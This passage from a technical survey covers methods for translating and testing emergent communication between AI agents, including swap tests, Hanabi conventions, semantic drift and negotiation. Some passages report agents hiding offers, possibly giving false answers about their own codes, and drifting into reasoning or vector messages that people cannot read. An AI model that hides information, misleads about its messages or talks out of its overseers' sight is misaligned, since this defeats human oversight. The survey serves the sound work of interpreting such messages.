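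The translator also treats the sender's behaviour, which it learns from a log, as fixed. For example, a seller's lowest acceptable price might be 20 or 50, with equal odds, and the goods might be worth 100 to the buyer. The seller's messages happen to reveal which price it is, but the buyer it trained with never learned to use them and always offered 50. (Lowe and colleagues found accidental signals of this sort.) A translator fitted to the log gets a perfect score. But if a buyer starts reading the translations and offers 20 whenever the message means 20, a seller whose lowest price is 20 makes nothing, where it used to make 30 on each sale. If it is still learning, it will switch to the other message. Both types of seller then send the same message, which carries 0 bits, and the translator still renders it as "my lowest price is 50", which is false half the time. Proposition 1 doesn't cover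 this case, because it describes a sender that doesn't react.

The most basic problem is that the method compares beliefs about the sender's present state, so it misses what a message conveys about the sender's next move. When one delivery robot sends "left" to another, it has observed nothing, so neither "left" nor "right" gives the receiver any information about the sender's present state. Both messages produce the same belief, q is 0, and the method rates "right" as a perfect translation of "left". If the receiver acts on that translation, both robots lose their point. The proposition rules this case out by assuming that the reward depends only on what the players observe and what the receiver does, not on where the sender goes next.

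A sender's plan sometimes shows in its present state. In the slides by Andreas and colleagues, one candidate phrase for the driving game is "after you", which drivers presumably say when they have stopped near a junction. The method would capture the fact that the driver has stopped, but not the offer to wait. It would also have trouble with a plan made several turns ago, because the researchers simplified the calculation by leaving out the agent's memory.

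### What to add for self-interested agents

The simplest addition is to widen the belief, so that it covers the sender's next action, a, as well as its state. The divergence for the pair then splits exactly in two:

divergence(s, a) = divergence(s) + average divergence of a, given s.

The tester can report the scores for state and action separately. If each robot goes to its announced door 90% of the time, translating "left" as "right" still scores 0 on the state, but 1.76 nats on the action. With the repaired weights, the proof of Proposition 1 also applies to games where the receiver's reward depends on the sender's next move, as long as the sender chooses that move without seeing what the receiver does.

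For a threat or a conditional promise, the tester has to record separately what the sender does next for each possible response from the receiver, including responses that are rare in the log.

The calculation must also include payoffs. If both players know them, they belong with what the receiver observes, and the tester should score translations separately for each set of payoffs. If only the sender knows them, they belong in the state s. The belief after "I need all the peppers" then includes how much the sender probably values peppers, which is the closest this method comes to capturing what the sender wants. The people whose phrases serve as translations must have played for the same stakes. A driver who says "I'm stuck" to a partner is probably stuck, but one racing the other car to a parking space may not be. The method therefore needs many games, since 382 were enough for only one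 set of payoffs.

To check whether a translation preserves the sender's reward, the tester can give one receiver the original message and an equally capable receiver the translation, then count how often they act differently. In a game with one move, if they differ in 5% of rounds, neither player's average reward can change by more than 5% of the range of its payoffs. This check would have found the problem in the stag hunt example, because Calliope's action changes every time. But it would also have approved "few" for "hexagon", so the tester needs both this check and the belief score.

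If being translated changes how the sender behaves, the tester can put the translator into the game, let the agents continue learning, and then refit the beliefs on the new log. A large change in q means that the old dictionary no longer matches how the sender uses its messages.

### Later translators

Newer methods can produce whole sentences or explicit rules, but most of the testing has stayed close to where it began. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, used software built for human languages that lack parallel texts. It learned from two separate piles, one of agents' messages about photographs and one of English captions, without being told which belonged together. (They describe the 2017 method as needing paired data, which Andreas and colleagues deny. It needs no list of messages with their English equivalents, but it does need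 people and agents to play the same game.)

All four of their games were referential. The translations scored between 6 and 9 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with human captions. Those scores are low, but the same system scored only 5.65 on Chinese captions, and 0.07 on messages from untrained agents. On a separate measure of how well the text fits the picture, the translations scored at most 0.19, compared with 0.29 for real captions and 0.15 for translations of the untrained agents' messages. The translations usually caught the main subject but sometimes added things that weren't in the picture, in one case "and a mouse".

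A fluent translation that invents details is a bigger risk in bargaining, where one invented clause could turn a request into a threat. A caption describes what the sender saw, so it can't serve as the reference for an instruction or an offer. Levy and colleagues suggest that future work translate a message into English and back, then test whether the original receiver can still use it. This check would suit instructions and offers better.

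*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) looks for rules instead of sentences. Its program groups messages by an attribute of the picture, such as the shape of an object, and finds positions where every message in the group has the same symbol. It then discards positions that have the same symbol in every message, whatever the group. In one set of protocols for simple drawings, seven of the ten positions were constant. The other three carried information about the shapes and whether they were filled, but not about how the shapes were arranged. Receivers for those protocols picked the right picture only 24% of the time.

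The rules were less useful on photographs, where accuracy was about 95%. Some senders seemed to have a separate sequence for each idea, such as skateboarding, with no reusable parts. Vanderplaetse and colleagues tested the program only on referential games and leave other tasks to later work. The program could probably handle instructions and announcements of plans if the tester grouped messages by what the receiver or the sender did next, though it would still find only rules that hold without exception.

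Some language-model agents now exchange vectors instead of text, so the problem of neuralese has returned on a larger scale. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such systems, estimates that one vector holds about 40,000 bits, compared with 15 for a token (a word or piece of a word), and notes that people need extra tools to read it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes one candidate tool, the natural language autoencoder. One model turns a vector from inside a language model into English, a second turns the English back into a vector, and training rewards the pair when the new vector is close to the original. The English is readable and informative, but it contains false claims about the text the model was processing, and further training doesn't make them rarer. Its developers built the autoencoder to explain a single model's internal states, and a tester who applied it to messages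 would need to check its output against what the agents saw and did.

In a recent analysis outside the referential game, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues studied agents that use coded instructions to treat a fictional alien. They had a language model split the codes into reusable parts and work out which combinations the code should allow. They then asked one agent to encode a meaning it had never sent, and its partner to decode the result. All three models they tested got some of these new codes right. The agents rarely put the right parts in the wrong order, which suggests that they had settled on a grammar.

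This comes nearer to testing an imperative protocol than anything in the 2017 experiments, because the meanings are procedures to carry out. But the game is fully cooperative, and the researchers note that they could work out the codes partly because they saw the environment as well as the messages. Asking an agent what a code means is also reliable only if the agent has no reason to mislead. A bargaining agent might give a false answer for the same reasons it might send a false message. The tester can check the answer by using it to predict how the agent's usual partner will respond to the code.

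## Testing instructions and coordination signals on a new partner

Two agents can succeed together every time while using the same signal in opposite ways, so an agent's success with its usual partner can be a poor guide to what its messages mean. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with simple learning programs in separate environments. The sender sees one of two states, red or green, and sends a signal. The receiver, which cannot see the state, opens or closes a switch. In each state, one act earns both agents a point and the other loses them a point, but neither agent knows which act is which, and the sender never sees what the receiver did. They share only the signal and the reward. Each agent plays both roles over many rounds and favours the uses of a signal that have earned points.

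Besides the reward, the researchers recorded "intent met", the share of rounds in which the receiver did what the sender would have done on getting the same signal. They call a round that earns the reward without meeting intent a "successful misunderstanding". After 10,000 rounds, pairs earned the maximum reward in all 1,000 runs, but intent was met in only 49% of rounds on average. In about 40% of runs the receiver almost always did what the sender would have done, and in another 40% it almost never did.

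### How two wrong readings cancel out

Suppose opening the switch is right for red and closing it is right for green. Agents P and Q have settled on these habits:

| Agent | When it sends | When it receives |
|---|---|---|
| P | X for red, Y for green | closes on X, opens on Y |
| Q | X for green, Y for red | opens on X, closes on Y |

When P sees red, it sends X, and Q correctly opens the switch. The receiver also acts correctly in the other three combinations of sender and state.

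But P itself closes the switch on X. If P assumes that Q uses the signals the same way, it will conclude that Q closed the switch and that closing is right for red. Both conclusions are false. Q sends X only for green, so if Q makes the same assumption about P, it will conclude that the state is green and that opening is right for green. Both of these are also false. In each agent, a mistake about the partner offsets a mistake about the task, so neither mistake ever shows up in the reward.

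A less alarming description is that P and Q have one code for messages from P to Q and another for messages from Q to P. Both codes work, and nothing in the reward makes them match, so they match about half the time. Two people who each speak their own language and understand the other's would also score zero for intent met, though few would say they misunderstand each other. The measure assumes that an agent sending a signal means the act it would itself take on receiving that signal. It can't be applied to the greenhouse sensor, which never acts, so the tester has to work out the intended act from the sensor's payoffs.

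The crossed codes become a problem when a third agent joins. When it receives X, the newcomer should open the switch if P sent the signal and close it if Q did, but these agents respond only to the signal, not to its sender. After another 10,000 rounds, the enlarged groups with crossed codes averaged only 80% of the maximum reward. Pairs that already used the signals the same way could add a third agent and return to full success.

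Groups of three that all played each other from the start did much better, with 99% of the maximum reward and intent met in 98% of rounds. The reason is a short chain of constraints:

1. If P sends X for red, Q and R must both open on X.
2. Q also sends to R, which opens on X, so Q must send X for red too.
3. P receives from Q, so P must open on X, which is now how it both sends and receives.

If Q and R never play each other, the chain breaks at step 2. With that restriction, intent was met in only half the rounds, and average reward fell from 0.99 to 0.71 once Q and R could also play each other. Four agents split into two groups, each playing only with the other group, failed in the same way, so a larger population isn't enough by itself. Kondylidis and colleagues got similar results with three states and three acts. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) reports that agents that communicate by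 sketching are easier for groups they have never met to understand if they trained in larger populations.

### Swapping the receiver

These results suggest a test in which the tester freezes the sender, replaces the usual receiver with a newcomer, and gives the newcomer either the original message or a translation. Using the original message is fair only if the newcomer has had a chance to learn the code. A person will usually need the translation, and the result then depends on the translation as well as the message.

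The newcomer's act needs two scores, and the tester should settle which act the sender wants before the newcomer moves.

| | Newcomer does what the sender wanted | Newcomer does something else |
|---|---|---|
| The act succeeds | probably understood | successful misunderstanding, or luck |
| The act fails | probably understood, but the sender was wrong | misread, refused or unable |

The newcomer should also have the same payoffs as the old receiver, so that it has no new reason to refuse.

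A newcomer may fail simply because it is bad at the task. To rule this out, the tester needs to measure its success rate without messages and with the same content sent in a language it already knows. The success rates below are for an invented task with four equally likely targets.

| No message | Known language | Sender's message | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95% | 95% | the newcomer understands |
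| 25% | 95% | 25% | it can do the task but gets nothing from this message |
| 25% | 95% | 5% | it takes the message to mean something else |
| 25% | 30% | 25% | it can't do the task or use messages, so the swap settles nothing |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | it doesn't need a message, so the swap settles nothing |

Chauhan and Bera (2026) ran controls much like these in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*. In one of their simulations, an aerial robot sees which of four sectors holds a goal and sends 2 bits to a ground vehicle, which has to drive there. Agents that had trained together succeeded 98% of the time. With partners from other training runs, success fell to 14%. Vehicles trained on a code the researchers wrote succeeded 99.9% of the time, so neither the driving nor the 2-bit limit was the obstacle.

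The best scripted vehicle without messages succeeded 24% of the time, versus 14% with messages from a new partner, which suggests that those messages were worse than none. Trained agents without messages never succeeded, because they had settled into a strategy that earned the smaller training rewards for partial progress. Compared with these agents, a 14% success rate would have looked like partial understanding. Relabelling the symbols to suit the new receiver left at least 77% of the gap, so the codes differed in more than which symbol stood for what.

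In another simulation, two humanoid robots carried an object by fixed handles. They succeeded 99.9% of the time without exchanging messages, because each could sense through the object what its partner was doing. Messages could add almost nothing, so success with a new partner in such a task is no evidence that the partner read them.

### Conventions in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi is the best-studied case of coordination signals that fail with new partners. Players see everybody's cards except their own and share a score of up to 25 for playing cards in the right order. Hints are limited, and each one points out the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Experienced players read more into a hint than its literal content. In the "finesse", for example, a player hints about one card to get a partner to play a different one.

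*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gives current scores for two-player games. Self-play pairs an agent with itself, and cross-play pairs it with partners it did not train with. Some of these partners learned from records of human games, while another, the Will-Hanabi bot, follows a rulebook that human players publish.

| Agent | Self-play | Other runs of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Rulebook bot |
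|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play network | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the rulebook | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Off-belief learning first trains agents to take hints literally, then lets each later level read more into them. The level-4 agent scores 24.1 with itself, and the rulebook bot scores 21.1 with itself. Their joint score of 5.2 is therefore hard to blame on a lack of skill on either side. (It also doesn't mean that they misread four-fifths of the hints. A game scores zero if the players use up their lives on failed plays, so a few bad misreadings can wipe out a good game.)

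The two Claude rows come close to the known-language control, because the same model wrote programs for the same game with and without the rulebook. Having the rulebook raised the score with the rulebook bot by 5.4 points but the self-play score by only 1.3, so most of the original shortfall came from not knowing the conventions. The rulebook didn't help with the bots trained on human games, where the score fell by about a point. The last row combines the two approaches. A neural network practised against itself and was also rewarded during training for choosing the same moves as a program that followed the rulebook.

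Many researchers report only cross-play between runs of the same method, and off-belief learning seems to have no problem on that measure. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) offers some support for this practice. In its tests, which covered only one game and one method, agents from different implementations did about as well together as agents from separate runs of one implementation. But all these agents share the method's way of settling on conventions, which a human rulebook may not match. Chirra and colleagues therefore treat a high score in this kind of cross-play as necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers.

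A fall in score also doesn't identify which convention failed. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) looks for the convention in individual plays. It calculates how likely each played card was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, and subtracts the actual failure rate. This "convention gap" was 26.2 percentage points for people, 21.7 for level 5 of off-belief learning and 1.6 for level 1. The gap doesn't measure skill, since people had a larger gap than level 5 but averaged fewer points a game (18.5 against 24.2).

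The largest difference was in hints that point to another card. When people played a card that no hint had touched, straight after a colour hint about a different card, only 5.7% of the plays failed. Going only by what the hints literally said, the chance of failure was 69.6%. Level 5 hardly ever made this play, so a person who used the finesse with such an agent would be giving an instruction it had never learned to recognise.

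Fukushima and Puphal also blocked the agents from making certain kinds of play. Blocking the kind that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points a game, but blocking random plays equally often lowered it by 0.27, so most of the loss came from general disruption. Blocking the top eight kinds together lowered the score by 1.84 points, whereas the losses from blocking each kind separately added up to 0.77. When one kind of play was blocked, the agents seem to have conveyed much the same thing through another. A tester who removes one kind of signal and sees little change therefore can't conclude that the signal meant nothing.

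### When both partners already know English

Language models share a language before they meet, but this doesn't give them a shared code for a new signal. In a game described in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), the sender sees a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or leave it off. The receiver sees only the light and guesses the animal. Both gain 10 if the guess is correct and lose 10 if it is wrong. The sender can instead give up 5 to remove the wall between the receiver and the animal, which guarantees a net 5. If each code is equally likely, signalling yields 0 on average, so strangers should remove the wall.

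In one game Gemini 3 Pro, as sender, used the light to mean a cat, after noting that there was no reason to prefer either code. GPT-5.2, as receiver, took the light to mean a dog, calling that the "natural convention". Gemini did well when paired with itself because it always made the same arbitrary choice, so a self-play test would have missed the problem. The models consistently removed the wall when Hayler and colleagues told them to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace. Without this instruction, more capable models don't reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

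If a language model still succeeds after its partner is swapped for another model, that result needs its own control. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared pairs with a shared history to artificial pairs without one. The models succeeded about equally often and reused about as many words in both kinds of pair, whereas people developed expressions specific to their partner. Success with a new partner may therefore come from the models' common background, and is not evidence that the original pair had built up a shared code.

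### Following the words or grasping the purpose

A newcomer may carry out an instruction correctly without knowing what it is for. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies this gap by comparing instructions with descriptions. In its task, a guide advises tourists who are picking mushrooms. There are nine kinds of mushroom, each with a value that depends on its colour and pattern, and a tourist sees three kinds at a time. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or describe a feature, such as "blue is worth −2".

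A tourist who takes a guide's instruction literally picks the named mushroom if it is in the patch and otherwise picks at random. The named kind appears in only a third of the possible patches, so the instruction is useless in the other two-thirds. A description of a feature helps wherever that feature appears. In simulations, instructions worked best when the tourist would visit only the patch the guide could see, and descriptions worked better for longer trips.

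The researchers then had people act as guides for tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. The 99 participants who passed the checks gave 2,772 pieces of advice. They preferred to give instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting more, and 96 of them used both.

Sumers and colleagues gave this advice to several simulated receivers. The literal receiver earned 0.79 per future patch on average. Another, which inferred from the advice what the guide probably valued and how far ahead the guide was thinking, earned 0.94. The improvement came mainly from instructions. If the guide chose the spotted red mushroom, for example, the second receiver could infer that spots or redness are probably good, and use that when the mushroom is missing.

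The tester can do the same by changing the situation so that the old action no longer works. Suppose a newcomer in the greenhouse can see that a bed is dry, and the usual instruction is to open the valve so that the bed gets water.

| Instruction and situation | Ignores messages, waters dry beds | Follows the words | Grasps the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Open the valve"; the valve works | opens it | opens it | opens it |
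| "Open the valve"; it is jammed, but there is a watering can | uses the can | does nothing useful | uses the can |
| "Keep the valve shut"; the valve works | opens it | keeps it shut | keeps it shut |

The jammed valve tests whether a receiver responds to a message's words or its purpose, but a receiver that ignores all messages also passes. The unusual instruction in the last row detects such a receiver. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses this approach with small language models, giving each the same input with a standard instruction and with one that asks for something else. A model that gives its standard answer both times has ignored the unusual instruction, however good the answer is. The newcomer must also know how to use a watering can, which the tester should check separately.

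A receiver can also guess a sender's purpose wrongly. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) describes a building game in which an instruction may ask for three green blocks and then "a yellow stack", without saying how tall the stack should be. One sender leaves out details only when the context supplies them, while a second sometimes leaves them out even when the obvious guess is wrong. A receiver that can distinguish what it was told from what it inferred should become less confident with the second sender and ask more questions.

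### When a shared language drifts

A swap can also reveal that a pair has stopped using English words in their English senses. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyse a sender that says "push red" or "push blue" and a receiver that pushes a button. Let i be the probability that the sender chooses the correct English instruction, and e the probability that the receiver obeys it in the English sense. Training on reward changes the two at rates proportional to

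change in i = e − ½, change in e = i − ½.

If i + e starts below 1, the pair ends up with the meanings reversed. For example, suppose the receiver starts mostly right, with e = 0.6, but the sender is poor, with i = 0.3. Then i rises at a rate of 0.1 while e falls at a rate of 0.2. The receiver unlearns English faster than the sender learns it, so they finish with a perfect score but use "push red" to mean "push blue".

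Training one receiver with two senders prevents it from adapting to a sender's mistakes if the senders start out alike and their tasks have opposite correct answers. Adapting to one sender's mistakes then makes the receiver do worse with the other. At the start these pressures cancel out, which gives both senders time to learn the receiver's English. The proof covers only this very simple game.

Jacob and colleagues also tested the idea in a strategy game, where a sender issues orders such as "attack with dragon" and a receiver controls the army. Both first learned to imitate people and then trained to win. The researchers later paired the receivers with the original sender, which still used words as people do.

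| Receiver trained on | Wins with its own sender | Wins with the original sender |
|---|---|---|
| one version of the game | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| three versions | 76.5% | 60.7% |

The second receiver does better after the swap, but it was also better before, and the two receivers' win rates fell by nearly the same amount (17.3 and 15.8 points). Part of the loss must come from the original sender's weaker strategy. The win rates alone are therefore modest evidence that training on several versions protects the language. In a control on another version of the game, the second receiver won 88.3% of games with a sender trained for that version and 33.2% with a random sender, which shows that the orders mattered.

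Checking which unit the receiver built after each order gives more direct evidence. Across all the units named, the probabilities of building the wrong unit added up to 2.98 for the first receiver and 1.98 for the second. The order "swordman" was especially likely to result in a spearman. Spearmen are slightly stronger in this game, so a receiver that misread the order this way won more often, and training reinforced the mistake.

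The same pressure acts on the reasoning that language models write for themselves. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that training which rewards only correct final answers sets no limit on how far this reasoning can drift from human language, whereas training on fixed examples does. They also found that separate training runs that started from the same model and used the same data drifted in different ways, so even a closely related model may be unable to understand the drifted text.

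## Reading the messages of negotiating agents

The partners in those tests all wanted the message to get through. Agents that bargain may not, so if a tester can't read their messages, the reason may be that one side prefers to give nothing away. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained neural networks to divide a pool of items and concluded that selfish agents could not make effective use of cheap talk. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, could not reproduce part of this result and gave a different explanation for the silence. (Angeliki Lazaridou is an author of both papers.)

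### The game

The game is the negotiation over peppers and cherries described earlier. Each game starts with a random pool of three types of item, with up to five of each, and each agent privately values an item of each type at a whole number from 0 to 10. The agents take turns, starting with agent A, and each either proposes a division or accepts its partner's latest proposal. Acceptance is binding, and each agent then earns its own value for the items it receives. If the accepted proposal is invalid, or nobody accepts before the turns run out, both earn nothing. The number of turns varies randomly between four and ten, so neither agent can be sure which offer will be the last.

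The researchers varied which channels were open between the agents. When the proposal channel was open, each agent saw the other's offers; when it was closed, agents still made proposals, but an agent that accepted one could not see what it was accepting. When the cheap-talk channel was open, each agent received a string of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 11, and the symbols had no meaning at the start.

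Selfish agents learned from their own earnings. Reward-sharing agents, which Cao and colleagues call "prosocial", learned from the pair's combined earnings.

### What the scores can and can't show

The scores below are the pair's combined earnings as a share of the most it could have earned.

| | Cheap talk only | No channel |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Reward-sharing agents | 0.99 | 0.95 |
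| Selfish agents, always ten turns | 0.74 | 0.23 |

In the first two rows, messages slightly help reward-sharing agents but do not help selfish ones. These figures are easier to judge after calculating what a pair could earn if neither agent knew anything about the other.

The most a pair of agents can earn from an item is the higher of the two values they place on it. If each value is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, this maximum averages 6.82. A division that ignores the values earns an average of 5 per item, or 73% of the maximum, whether one agent takes everything or a coin toss settles each item.

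Now suppose one agent divides the pool using only its own values, keeping every item worth 5 or more to it and giving away the rest. It keeps an item with probability 6/11, at an average value of 7.5. The items it gives away are worth 5 on average to its partner:

6/11 × 7.5 + 5/11 × 5 = 6.36.

This is 93% of the maximum. (Averaging the shares game by game, instead of dividing one average by the other, would move both figures by a point or two.)

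The selfish agents therefore earned about as much as they would have if neither side's values had affected the division. The reward-sharing agents reached 0.95 with hardly any communication, so messages could add at most five points, and added four.

A score of 0.95 is slightly more than one agent can achieve by dividing the pool on its own. The difference is too small to prove anything, but Lazaridou and Baroni warn that agents may exchange information through the number of turns they take, regardless of what their messages contain. For example, an agent with strong preferences could refuse to accept until it had made the division itself.

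Combined earnings also don't show how much each agent earned. Noukhovitch and colleagues report that, among the original selfish agents, agent B took nearly everything when there was no channel. With cheap talk, the two agents split the pool fairly evenly, though their behaviour never settled down. The combined scores were 0.77 and 0.75, respectively. A tester who looked only at those scores would conclude that the channel made no difference, when it had apparently changed how the agents divided the items.

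The last row of the table shows that the comparison also depends on how the game ends. In the ten-turn version, the selfish agents scored about three times as much with messages (0.74) as without them (0.23). The score with messages is again about what a division that ignores the values would earn, and the score without them is far below that. If the deals in the no-channel games also ignored the values, about two-thirds of those games ended without a valid deal. The channel seems to have helped these agents reach a deal, but there is no sign that it helped them give each item to whoever valued it more.

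### What the probes found

Cao and colleagues trained probes to predict the accepted proposal and the agents' private values from the messages.

| What the probe predicted | With the messages | Without them | Share of errors the messages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted proposal, selfish agents | 94% | 94% | none |
| Accepted proposal, reward-sharing agents | 80% | 57% | 53% |
| Agent B's values, reward-sharing agents | 81% | 20% (chance) | 76% |

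The selfish agents' messages did not improve the probe's predictions. Its accuracy with messages was highest for these agents, but it was just as high without the messages. The deals probably followed a habit. If one agent nearly always gets the same part of the pool, the probe only has to learn which part. This would fit the combined score of 0.75, because a habitual division does not depend on what the items are worth to each agent.

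The reward-sharing agents' messages revealed a good deal about agent B's values, which are hard to guess from anything else in the game. A probe can't show that agent A used this information, but the score of 0.99 is good evidence that it did, since an agent that divides the pool alone, knowing only its own values, can't score much above 0.93.

The 80% for the accepted proposal is harder to interpret because the messages might state an offer or reveal the values that lead to it. A message such as "KKX" could mean something like "two peppers for me" or "I like peppers". A translator would have to know which, and this probe can't distinguish them.

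Translating the agents' messages would also take more than one dictionary. Cao and colleagues used rank correlations to compare how different pairs in a community of agents used the symbols. Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and unrelated rankings have a correlation near 0. The correlations ranged from about −0.23 to 0.27, so knowing how one pair used its symbols was little help with another pair. Lazaridou and Baroni add that an agent may use different codes for the same meaning in different roles, and that something similar happened in this experiment.

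Pooling the logs of such pairs can hide what their messages convey, just as pooling the pallet and parcel rounds hid the receiver's responses. If there are enough games, the tester should fit a separate probe for each role in each pair.

### A result that did not reproduce

Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the selfish version of the experiment with the original training settings. The original code was not public, so they consulted its authors. They spent several weeks looking for the cause of the remaining differences.

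The new agents' results largely matched the original ones for visible proposals. When there was no channel, one agent again took nearly everything, but this time it was agent A instead of B. With cheap talk, the original agents had split the pool fairly evenly, but the new ones behaved as if the channel weren't there, and agent A took nearly everything.

An earlier partial reproduction, ASAPP Research's *emergent-comms-negotiation* (2017), also got different results. Reward-sharing agents scored about 0.83 with cheap talk alone and at least 0.90 with no channel, the reverse of the order Cao and colleagues reported. Some of these runs were unfinished, so they are weak evidence about which condition is better. They do show how much the training settings can matter, since selfish agents with both channels open scored about 0.25 in one run and at least 0.80 in another that gave smaller bonuses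 for varying their behaviour.

The two main studies agree that selfish agents got little use out of cheap talk, but they disagree about why. Cao and colleagues suggested that the agents' interests were too opposed, or that the agents would have to play each other repeatedly before talk became useful. The invented code may also have been too hard to learn.

### An agent that hid its offers

To test whether difficulty was the obstacle, Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the strings of symbols with a mask. For each type of item, an agent chose whether to show or hide that part of its actual proposal. (The printed formula applies the mask to the agent's values, but the text and the conclusions refer to its proposals.) An agent could communicate its whole proposal by always choosing "show", which is very easy to learn.

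The rewards did not change. Agent B seemed to be trying to communicate, while agent A hid everything.

Agent A gains when B can't see its proposals, because B's decision to accept or refuse then can't depend on how generous A has been. A therefore loses nothing by asking for the whole pool, and B might as well accept, since a bad deal is no worse than no deal. When proposals are visible, B can turn down the greedy ones and wait for something better, and the two end up with much more equal shares.

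Suppose the pool holds one pepper and one cherry. The pepper is worth 8 to A and 2 to B, and the cherry is worth 2 to A and 8 to B. If A takes both, it earns 10 and B earns nothing. If each takes its favourite, they earn 8 each. The second deal raises the pair's total from 10 to 16, but A earns 2 points less. If A can get both items by keeping quiet, it has no reason to help find the deal that is better for the pair.

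In Farrell and Rabin's example, Sally keeps quiet about the two tasks for the same reason. She can say "no comment" in English, and the mask gives agent A a way to say it too.

A always hid its offers, which suggests that showing them had reduced its reward earlier in training. If showing them had made no difference to its reward, training would not have pushed A toward hiding them, and its choices could have drifted either way.

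Everything the masked channel shows is true, however, so it isn't cheap talk. The experiment shows that A would not reveal its real offers, but not what A would say if it could also lie. A's messages would then probably be uninformative, because A wants B to accept whatever the offer is. A would gain by claiming "you get half" after every proposal, so B would have no reason to believe it.

### Changing how the game ends

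If A stays silent because silence benefits it, changing the rules to remove that benefit should change A's behaviour. Noukhovitch and colleagues removed the action for accepting a proposal, so a game ended in a deal only when an agent repeated the proposal its partner had just made.

An agent can no longer win everything just because its partner accepts blindly, since the partner has to name the same division. There are 216 possible proposals (six quantities for each of three types), so matching an unseen one by luck is unlikely. Both agents now did equally badly without a channel. They both earned more with cheap talk, though the rewards fluctuated and remained low overall.

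This is good evidence that selfish agents can learn to use cheap talk in a negotiation, but weaker evidence that they learn to discuss what the items are worth to them. The new rule turns part of the negotiation into a coordination problem, like the two robots choosing a door, and a message that only names a division would be enough to solve it. Noukhovitch and colleagues report the rewards for this version but no probes, so it isn't clear whether the messages conveyed offers, values or both.

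### What the theory rules out

In Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, a small conflict of interest rules out only exact communication. Crawford and Sobel conclude that messages can be more informative when preferences are more similar, which would make no sense if every conflict prevented communication. Cao and colleagues, however, read the model as ruling out communication whenever there is any finite conflict of interest, and took their result for selfish agents to agree with it. Lazaridou and Baroni's survey later repeated that the result corroborates game theory.

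The model also has only one informed sender and one receiver, who chooses a point on a scale. In a negotiation, both sides have private information and make offers, and they may exchange several messages before agreeing. A tester who wants to know how much talk a negotiation allows needs a theory of bargaining.

In *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) study a seller and a buyer who can talk before the seller posts prices. They prove that talk cannot make either side better off when a single good is sold once. A buyer would always say whatever leads to the lowest price, so the seller learns nothing. Talk can help if there are several goods, several units of one good or repeated sales, or if the seller knows something that affects what the good is worth to the buyer.

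In their example, a dealer has one car, either red or blue, that costs the dealer $30. Half the buyers are sticklers, who would pay $40 for a car in their favourite colour and nothing for the other. The rest are enthusiasts, who would pay $48 for their favourite colour and $46 for the other. Each colour is the favourite of half the buyers in each group. If the buyer says nothing, the dealer does best to ask $46, a price no stickler will pay. If the buyer instead names a favourite colour before learning the car's colour, the dealer asks $40 when the car matches and $46 when it doesn't. The dealer's average profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's average gain rises from $0.50 to $2.

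But an enthusiast who prefers red gains no more on average by saying so than by saying "blue", if the two colours are equally likely. The truthful statement earns the buyer $8 if the car is red and nothing if it is blue, while the false one earns $2 if the car is red and $6 if it is blue, so both average $4. Truthfulness is therefore an equilibrium, but an agent that learns by trial and error would have no incentive to remain truthful.

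The negotiation game has three types of item, so it is closer to the cases in which talk can help than to the sale of a single good. The comparison is loose because the buyer in this model can't make counter-offers, but it still shows that a conflict over price doesn't by itself make talk useless.

### Working through another negotiation log

The first step is to compare each agent's reward with and without the channel. This comparison is also useful for language models. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), joint efficiency under competitive conditions was 18.0% without talk and 63.2% with it. The tester should also calculate what the agents could earn without any information about each other, as with the 73% and 93% above, to see how much messages could help.

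A third condition, in which each agent can see the other's real offers, helps explain why a channel has no effect. The rewards below are invented, and agent A's is listed first in each cell.

| Pair | No channel | Cheap talk | Offers visible | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90, 10 | 89, 11 | 55, 55 | A gains from silence |
| Second | 20, 20 | 21, 20 | 60, 60 | both would gain from information, but they haven't learned a code or can't believe each other |
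| Third | 20, 20 | 45, 40 | 60, 60 | the messages help both agents |

Cheap talk helps the first two pairs almost not at all, but for different reasons. More training might help the second pair, whereas the first is unlikely to start communicating until the rules or the payoffs change. If the reason is still unclear, the tester can let the agents mask their offers and record how often each one does so. An agent that hides nearly everything when revealing would be easy is probably withholding information because training has rewarded it for doing so.

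The next step is to find out what the messages are about, with separate probes for three things:

- the sender's values, such as how much a pepper is worth to it
- its current offer
- its intentions, such as whether it will accept the next proposal or hold out for more

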